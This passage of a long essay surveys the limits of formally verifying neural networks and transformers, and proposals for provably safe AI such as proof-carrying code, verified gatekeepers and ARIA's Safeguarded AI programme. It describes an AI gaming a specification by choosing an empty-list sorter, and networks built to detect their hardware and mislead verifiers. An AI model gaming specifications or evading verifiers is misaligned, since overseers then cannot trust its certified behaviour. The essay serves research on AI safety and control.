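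Each unit is either on or off, so an exact verifier can check each pattern of on and off units separately. Within one pattern the network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly decide whether it can produce a forbidden output. A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ patterns, but often far fewer occur. Agarwal's test network, on which interval bounds gave inconclusive results, had two inputs and 32 hidden units. If those units are ReLUs in a single layer, each one switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of inputs. Thirty-two lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, so an exact verifier would have at most 529 cases to check.

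### How the number format decides the question

Language models use a different design, the transformer. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) says that verification tools have made substantial progress on feedforward networks, but that transformers remain largely out of reach. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) likewise says that researchers have tackled transformers only "sparingly".

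*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformer encoders, which read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. An encoder turns each symbol into a list of numbers that represents the symbol and its position. In each layer, attention heads score how relevant every position is to the current one and mix in numbers from positions with high scores. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether the encoder accepts at least one string. If acceptance stands for harm, this means deciding whether any input is harmful.

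Strings can have any length, so a verifier cannot try them all. Sälzer and colleagues prove that satisfiability is undecidable for encoders with exact numbers and attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions. Their proof uses square tiles that fit together only if the colours of their touching edges match. A set of tiles can force each row of a pattern to record the next step of a Turing machine's run. The encoder reads a list of tiles, uses the position numbers to identify neighbouring tiles, and checks that they match.

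The result still holds if an encoder is limited to about log n bits of precision per number for an input of n symbols. An input of a million symbols then requires about 20 bits per number, but no fixed number of bits is enough for every input.

Verifying encoders without position numbers can also be undecidable. Such an encoder cannot detect the order of symbols, but averaging lets it compare how often each one occurs. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) explains that this lets it test polynomial equations. For example, an encoder can accept a string with x copies of "a" and y copies of "b" exactly when x² − 2y² = 1, as with three copies of "a" and two of "b" in any order. Deciding whether an encoder accepts at least one string is therefore at least as hard as Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable.

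Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits for each number, and Sälzer and colleagues prove that satisfiability is then decidable. Rounding limits what attention can do. In the standard 16-bit format, for example, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so if an attention head spread its attention evenly over 40 million positions, each weight would round to zero. Sälzer and colleagues compare the effect of fixed-width arithmetic to that of limiting input length.

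Checking still takes a lot of computation. With fixed-width arithmetic, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The problem is itself in NEXPTIME if the position numbers repeat periodically, as they commonly do in practice.

A limit on input length also makes the problem decidable, whatever the number format. Its complexity depends on how the limit counts towards the size of the problem. If a limit of n symbols adds n to the size, the problem is NP-complete for the encoders in the undecidability proof. If the limit adds only the number of digits in n, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, because a ten-digit limit can allow inputs of a billion symbols.

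### Weaker models that are harder to check

Bergsträßer and colleagues study transformers with "unique hard attention", in which each attention head copies numbers from the single position with the highest score. Every number these transformers calculate fits in a modest number of bits, polynomial in the size of the transformer. But deciding whether one of them accepts any string at all is EXPSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with exponential memory. Deciding whether two of them accept the same strings is also EXPSPACE-complete.

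These transformers are less powerful than finite automata, which can recognise every set of strings the transformers can and some the transformers cannot. Yet the transformers are harder to check because they are so compact. A verifier can determine whether an automaton accepts at least one string, in time polynomial in the automaton's size, but Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the smallest automaton equivalent to a given transformer can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer.

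Their proof shows how a small transformer can check the record of a very long computation. The record has rows of 2^N cells, and each cell has an N-bit label. With N = 4, the labels in each row count up from 0000 to 1111. One attention head compares each label with the previous one to check that it has gone up by one. Another finds the most recent cell with the same label, which is the cell directly above in the previous row, and checks that the two cells are compatible. The transformer only needs enough parts to handle N bits, but it can verify a run of a Turing machine that uses 2^N squares of tape.

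Some of these transformers have a size polynomial in n but accept no string shorter than 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸ symbols, which is too long for anyone to type. A developer who only cares about inputs of up to 1,000 tokens can ignore such inputs. Deciding whether a harmful short input exists is in NP, because such an input is itself a short solution that anyone can check by running the transformer.

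A small design change can also reduce the computation that checking requires. With backward-only attention, the problem is EXPSPACE-hard if ties for the top score are resolved to the latest position, but it is in NEXPTIME if every layer resolves them to the earliest.

| System | Inputs considered | Cost of deciding whether any input is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Fixed size | NP-complete |
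| Encoder with exact or growing precision | Any length | Undecidable |
| The same encoder | Up to n symbols, with n added to the problem's size | NP-complete |
| Encoder with fixed-width numbers | Any length | Decidable but NEXPTIME-hard |
| Transformer with unique hard attention | Any length | EXPSPACE-complete |

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita's objection that finite hardware offers no general guarantee rests on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and the relations between them. A finite structure is a finite set of objects and a list of which relations hold. Some sentences are true in every finite structure, such as "if the objects stand in a line, one of them is last". Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all such sentences.

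The proof represents the run of a Turing machine T as a grid, with a row for each step and a column for each square of tape. A sentence of first-order logic can state that the first row contains the starting tape, that each later row follows from the one before by T's rules, and that T halts in some row. A finite grid that fits this description exists exactly when T halts. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when T runs forever, and no procedure can confirm this for every machine that runs forever.

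Every grid is finite but can be arbitrarily large, and the undecidability comes from this lack of a size limit. A verifier can test any sentence on a given structure by going through its objects. It can also test the sentence on every structure with up to a million objects, since there are finitely many. Trakhtenbrot's theorem therefore does not apply to a device of known size.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that an advanced AI needs a guarantee for every configuration that its self-modification might produce. But the program of a closed device with M bits of memory occupies some of those bits, so every rewritten version is already among the 2^M states that a verifier can check. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about self-modification covers all Turing machines, so it assumes unlimited memory.

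Adding memory restores the undecidability argument only if the system can add it without limit. If an agent can expand to at most B bits, a verifier can treat it as a B-bit device from the start. Without a limit, the agent can simulate any Turing machine, so the halting problem and Rice's theorem apply directly and Trakhtenbrot's theorem isn't needed. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) concerns one such system, a transformer that writes intermediate text and reads it back. The text acts as the tape, so its length must be unlimited.

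Physics may also limit how much information a machine can hold. By a common estimate, the observable universe can hold about 10¹²² bits. That limit would make every question about an agent inside the universe decidable in principle, but it would be too large to be of any use to a verifier.

A developer can still certify some agents that have unlimited external storage. Suppose the agent's processor has M bits of memory, and the requirement is that the agent never sends a certain command. The verifier can assume that anything might come back from storage at any time, and check every state the processor could then reach. There are at most 2^M such states, so the check always ends. If the agent doesn't send the command in any of them, it is safe whatever its storage contains. However, this verifier rejects any agent whose safety depends on what it has stored.

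### Which costs are proved

Some of these resource requirements are proven. A computer with substantially more memory than another can simulate the smaller one and give the opposite answer, so by a diagonal argument it can solve problems that the smaller one cannot. Exponential memory is therefore strictly more powerful than polynomial memory. This implies that any complete verifier for transformers with unique hard attention needs exponential memory in the worst case. Quantum hardware cannot avoid this, because it can reduce the memory needed to its square root at best, which is still exponential.

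A similar argument proves that no deterministic algorithm can solve a NEXPTIME-hard problem in polynomial time. That proof does not apply to computers that use randomness or quantum mechanics, although few researchers expect either kind to be fast enough.

Other lower bounds on verification time depend on conjectures. Verifying ReLU networks takes more than polynomial time only if P and NP are different, which nobody has proved. Bergsträßer and colleagues state that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can decide their problem in less than doubly exponential time.

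Yao (2025) overlooks this difference in *The Alignment Trap*, which argues that verifying the safety of an AI's policy is coNP-complete, meaning as hard as confirming that a 3-SAT formula has no solution. According to the paper's summary, the obstacle "isn't about finding a clever shortcut". But coNP-completeness does not rule out a shortcut, because one exists if P equals NP.

The main evidence that P and NP differ is that people have looked for fast algorithms for NP-complete problems for decades without success. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), calls this worth noting but "not mathematical evidence". He finds it more persuasive that a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, but acknowledges that this isn't proof either.

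### The refuted hypothesis

In October 2026, a widely used conjecture of this kind turned out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case on formulas with n variables. A stronger version, SETH, states roughly that exhaustive search is close to optimal when clauses can be long enough.

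OpenAI announced a refutation of ETH on 26 October, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared the next day. Here 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model had found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies' algorithms also count the solutions. In *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), John D. Cook reported that there was a simpler refutation by 28 November.

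Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the exponent in OpenAI's running time as at most a constant times n log log n / √(log n). With a constant of 1 and base-2 logarithms, this is still about 0.97n for a million variables, so the improvement over exhaustive search appears extremely slowly as n grows. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that even the faster of OpenAI's two versions performs an exhaustive search unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is too large for any computer to store.

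The refutation therefore has no direct effect on practical verification. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind many practical 3-SAT solvers. That method assigns values to variables until it reaches a contradiction, then adds a clause to avoid repeating the mistake.

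But many lower bounds relied on ETH and no longer have that support. Under ETH, the translation of 3-SAT into ReLU networks implied that the worst-case time to verify a network grows exponentially with the number of units. That argument no longer works, but as Fortnow points out, the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false, and the new algorithm does not speed up every problem in NP. A developer could translate a network with fixed-width numbers into a 3-SAT formula, but the formula would need roughly one variable for each logic gate. A network with 1,000 input bits might need billions of gates, and trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs would then be faster than running the new algorithm.

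The refutation also shows a gap in Gumbau Mezquita's argument about fixed devices, which states that if P and PSPACE are different, some requirements have no "sub-exponential verification procedure". That assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures. For example, 3-SAT now has a sub-exponential algorithm, even though P and NP may still be different.

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. If P equals NP, an ordinary computer could verify ReLU networks in polynomial time, as well as transformers with a fixed limit on input length. It could also efficiently find a formal proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. Even then, a complete verifier for transformers with unique hard attention and inputs of any length would need exponential memory, and the halting problem would still be undecidable, because neither result depends on an unproved assumption.

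## What a proof can guarantee about a physical AI system

Undecidability and worst-case complexity limit verifiers that must handle every system in a given class. A developer building one system needs a proof about that system only, and can choose a design that makes the proof easier. Two overlapping groups of researchers have proposed that advanced AI run only with such a proof.

### Proposals for provable safety

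*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful hardware should run only proof-carrying code. An AI may write both the program and the proof that it meets its specification. People control the specification and the program that checks the proof, but they don't have to understand the AI or the proof. The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but the time needed to check one is only proportional to its length. A checker for Metamath, a formal language that can express all of mainstream mathematics, can be written in 300 lines of Python.

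Other machines would make similar checks before acting. A DNA synthesiser would block requests to make certain pathogens. AI chips would stop working unless they kept receiving cryptographic tokens, so whoever issued the tokens could shut the AI down. Most of the programs would be ordinary code, which is easier to verify than a neural network. Neural networks would learn how to do a task, and other AI tools would translate what they had learned into that code.

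Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of plans with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

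They grade each component by how much safety it would provide. World models, for example, range from a black-box simulator trained on data to a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. The AI itself can remain a black box, as long as the verifier approves each output before it takes effect.

### Why undecidability does not refute these plans

Every sound verifier that always stops fails to certify some safe programs. These plans run only certified programs, so the developer changes a rejected program or writes another. Undecidability would defeat the plans only if no useful AI could be proved safe, and no theorem shows that.

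Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that provable safety is the only path to controllable AI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that a sentence can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies them. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, any safety property that has no proof can be violated in some way, which a powerful AI may find.

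If a closed device with finite memory is safe, its safety can be proved, because the record of an exhaustive search is itself a proof. This does not always hold with unlimited memory. For example, a program that searches a consistent theory T for a contradiction, and does harm only if it finds one, is safe, but T cannot prove it. The completeness theorem implies only that the program does harm in some structure that satisfies T's axioms. That structure contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number, and the harm occurs at a step with such a number, which no real machine reaches.

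Even for a finite system, a proof of safety can exist but be too long to write down. If every safe ReLU network had a proof of polynomial length, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which few researchers expect. So failing to find a proof of safety does not show that a system is unsafe. A developer may still refuse to run an unproven system as a precaution, but this will exclude some safe systems.

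### What AI-written proofs change

Most of the effort in formal verification used to go into finding proofs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified seL4, an operating system core written in about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took about 20 person-years and ran to about 200,000 lines. Ammann recounts in *Safeguarded AI* that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the effort needed for a proof has grown steeply with the size of the software.

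AI is now removing much of this work. Tegmark and Omohundro report that AI could prove 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. By October 2026, AI was producing computer-checked proofs of new research results, including the refutation of ETH. Start-ups are applying the same methods to software. *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) describes a London company whose tool searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules.

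The prover's hardware does not matter, because the same short program can check a proof from any source.

An easy proof does not help a developer who has specified the wrong thing. Suppose the specification for a sorting program states only that its output must be in ascending order. A program that always outputs an empty list meets this specification, and the proof is very short. An AI that searches for the easiest program to verify may well choose it. The developer also has to require that the output contain exactly the items in the input.

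In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple points out that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to game than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. An AI can still exploit the specification without deceiving the checker, as in the empty-list example. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then examine more carefully.

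Sorting can be specified in two lines, but it is far harder to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. A measurable substitute for harm may track harm well in ordinary situations but stop doing so once an AI optimises for the substitute.

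### ARIA's programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an energy grid, while a verified "gatekeeper" checked its outputs. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only in this way.

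In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI models, because Dalrymple expected general models to acquire the necessary skills anyway. It moved the £18 million set aside for this to software for writing and checking proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, Dalrymple's successor as director, writes that AI progressed faster than expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely.

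ARIA's current £20 million call, described in *Funding opportunities*, will give three to six teams about £2.5–3.5 million each to build critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Other teams will attack the results. Dalrymple's leading candidate in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

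This goal is easier to achieve than the original one, because a world model for a firewall mainly has to describe what an attacker can send and do, whereas one for an energy grid must also cover weather, machinery and people. But success would provide little evidence about whether a gatekeeper could control a powerful general-purpose AI.

### The critics' case

Critics of provable safety mostly accept the mathematics but doubt the models of the world that the proofs rely on. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson also argues that, even with such rules, data about the starting conditions would be too poor for strong guarantees about an AI in the real world. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, adds that researchers do not know what much of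 human RNA does, so a model that could prove a molecule harmless is "wildly past the state of the art". He welcomes verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

These objections are much stronger against some proposals than others. A DNA synthesiser can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and a proof that it never makes a listed sequence requires no biology, although biologists must still decide what goes on the list. But Tegmark and Omohundro also want molecule-designing AI systems to release only designs that are provably safe for humans. Such a proof would require the model that Hatfield-Dodds says nobody can build.

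Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model does not have to predict everything, because it can allow for a set of possible behaviours and the verifier can check all of them. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second and needs half a second to stop. If its world model includes every way people could move at up to 3 metres per second, the robot can brake whenever someone comes within 2 metres, without predicting where anyone will walk. In half a second the person covers at most 1.5 metres and the robot at most 0.5, so the robot has stopped by the time they could touch. The proof does not cover a cyclist who approaches at 6 metres per second, because the model leaves out speeds that high.

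They also argue that an AI could carry out complicated harmful plans only if accurate world models were possible, so developers could have such models too. This reply is weaker because the AI's model might be spread across the weights of a network that nobody can audit. A safety proof also has to cover every route to harm, not just the one that a harmful plan needs to succeed.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, but explicit assumptions can still be false. By their formula, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9% for a thousand steps but only 37% for a million.

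Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest certifying an AI for a limited period and monitoring whether events still fit the world model. If they do not, a simpler backup system would take over, because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. Monitoring helps most when a false assumption shows up before it causes harm. The robot's sensors might detect the cyclist 10 metres away, but a molecule's toxicity may go unnoticed until it injures someone.

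Ben Goertzel, whom Yampolskiy quotes, raises a more basic worry, that a proof's relevance might "go out the window when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are extremely accurate within known limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those limits. A revision of quantum gravity would not change how a computer chip works. Errors in the description of a particular chip are a more likely problem.

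### Verified software on real chips

A proof about a program assumes that the hardware runs it correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. In the best-known attack of this kind, Rowhammer, a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. The proof that the program cannot write to those rows is still valid, but it assumes memory in which reading one row does not change another.

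Rounding can cause the same problem without an attacker. Many neural network verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but chips round numbers. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so it can store 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2 but not 2²⁴ + 1. Suppose a network adds 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴. The exact sum is 1, and a chip that adds the two large numbers first gets this answer. A chip that adds from left to right rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴ and gets 0. If the network does something harmful whenever the sum is 0, it is safe in exact arithmetic and on the first chip but harmful on the second.

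Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that such errors undermine real certificates. They used a verifier to certify that no sufficiently small change to an image would alter the label a network gives it. They adjusted the brightness of images until the verifier could only just certify them, then found changes within the certified range that did alter the label when the network ran on a computer.

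In 2025 Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity built networks that detect features of the system they run on, such as the order and precision of its additions, and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. Some of those verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but this guarantees only that their results are correct for the network computed in exact arithmetic, not for the network as it runs on the chip.

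A verifier can also allow for the chip's rounding. When a chip adds n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order, the error is at most about (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For the three numbers above, this limit is about 4, which is more than the difference between 0 and 1, so the verifier would not certify the network. For a thousand numbers between −1 and 1, the limit is about 0.06, and a sum that stays more than 0.06 from the danger threshold is safe on any such chip.

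These limits can grow across many layers until the verifier certifies very little. Szász and his co-authors argue that a guarantee for the deployed network takes much more computation than one for the exact network. A developer can avoid the problem by using whole numbers, because their sums come out the same in any order as long as no sum is too large to store. Digital circuits are designed to follow exact rules, so engineers can largely close the gap between the model and the device.

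### Mortal computation

In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving up the requirement that a program run identically on every machine, which digital computers use a lot of energy to meet. He suggested using cheap analog hardware in which every device is slightly different, and letting each device learn to exploit its own peculiarities. The connection strengths learned on one device would not work on another, so a device's knowledge would be lost when its hardware failed. Hinton called this "mortal computation" and suggested that it might be the only way to run a network with a trillion connections on a few watts.

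The behaviour of such a device depends on its connection strengths and also on physical details that nobody has written down and that engineers can measure only approximately. There may therefore be no exact program to verify.

There is also no exact program to copy, so Hinton proposed transferring knowledge by training a second device to imitate the first one's outputs. The two would agree closely on the training examples but might differ on other inputs, like Agarwal's systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06, so a safety certificate for the first device would not cover the second.

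A noisy device of fixed size has limited memory, so undecidability is not the main obstacle to verifying it. Blanc and Bournez's search can certify a noisy system that is safe with some margin, but it needs a formula for how the system changes. For a mortal device, measurements would have to replace that formula.

If engineers know that the device stretches distances by at most some factor L, they can measure its behaviour at a grid of states and calculate how far it could differ at the states in between. With three variables between 0 and 1, a grid with a spacing of 0.01 has about a million points. With ten variables it has about 10²⁰, and testing them all at a million measurements per second would take about three million years. The factor L is also an assumption about the device, which may change as it ages.

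Engineered cells present a similar difficulty. Electronic logic gates use standard signal levels, so engineers can connect them without testing each one. Goñi-Moreno explains that genetic gates have no such standard, and that engineers must measure each gate's range of responses to find out which ones work together.

A digital gatekeeper avoids much of this problem. Like the filter that Melo and colleagues propose, it removes the need to verify the device itself, so the guarantee is the same whether the device is analog hardware, living cells or a hypercomputer. But the device must have no way to act except through the gatekeeper.

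### Computing without a program

Some devices do not produce separate outputs that a filter can approve one at a time. Jaeger, Noheda and van der Wiel (2023) contrast two kinds of computing in *Toward a formal theory for computing machines*. In algorithmic computing, a machine transforms symbols step by step, as a person does in arithmetic. In what they call cybernetic computing, a system continuously turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, as a brain does while a person walks. They want a theory of computing that starts from what engineers can measure in a device instead of from symbols.

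Their example is a steam engine's governor. As the engine speeds up, spinning weights swing outwards and gradually close the steam valve. Jaeger and colleagues describe this with the rule p′ = K(d − s), where p is the valve opening, p′ is its rate of change, s is the engine's speed, d is the desired speed and K is a constant. The governor has no program, but an engineer can still prove it is safe.

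Suppose the engine obeys s′ = ap − bs, so that steam speeds it up and friction slows it down. Let e be the amount by which the speed exceeds the desired speed d, and let x be the amount by which the valve opening exceeds the setting that would hold the speed at d. The two rules become x′ = −Ke and e′ = ax − be. The quantity V = ax² + Ke² then changes at the rate −2Kbe², which is never positive, so V never increases. If a, b and K are all 1, and the engine starts with x = 3 and e = 4, V starts at 25, so the speed can never exceed d by more than 5.

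Engineers call V a Lyapunov function. The goal of Ammann's programme is to have AI find similar certificates for systems too complicated for people to analyse, including neural networks that control power grids. Such a function can be very hard to find but is much easier to check.

The proof applies to the equations above, and a real valve may behave differently. If the valve responds more than about 1.2 time units late, the same governor makes the speed swing further and further from its target. The calculation with V is still correct for those equations, but they leave out the delay.

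Jaeger and colleagues accept that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system whose equations are known, and they do not claim that such devices exceed Turing machines. For the novel materials they hope to use, though, engineers may not know the equations well enough for a proof.

### Wolpert's limits on inference

In 2008 the physicist David Wolpert proved limits on prediction that do not depend on any model of computation or any particular laws of physics. His theory starts with the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device has a setup, such as a typed question, and a yes-or-no conclusion. The history of the universe determines both.

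The device can infer a yes-or-no fact if it has one setup for the question "is the answer yes?" and another for "is the answer no?", and its conclusion is correct in every history that contains either setup. The definition allows the device to reach its conclusion by any means, including predicting, observing, remembering or even causing the fact.

Wolpert proved that if two devices can each be set up in any of their possible ways, regardless of how the other is set up, at most one of them can infer the other's conclusion.

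Suppose they could. Some possible history has V set up to answer "will A conclude no?" and A set up to answer "will V conclude yes?" If both are right in that history, V concludes yes exactly when A concludes no, and A concludes yes exactly when V concludes yes, which is a contradiction.

The theorem applies to quantum computers, exact analog machines and hypercomputers, because it assumes nothing about how V and A work. Its proof is another diagonal argument, with physical setups instead of program texts. But the theorem restricts a safety verifier very little, because it rules out only mutual inference. V may be able to infer A's conclusions as long as A cannot infer V's. A developer who wants V to predict A's answers therefore has a reason to keep V's verdicts from A.

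The theorem also allows V to certify that A is harmless. Suppose A can only display yes or no on a screen, and neither answer can cause harm. V can then correctly certify that A is harmless without predicting which answer A will give, even if A can predict every verdict V reaches.
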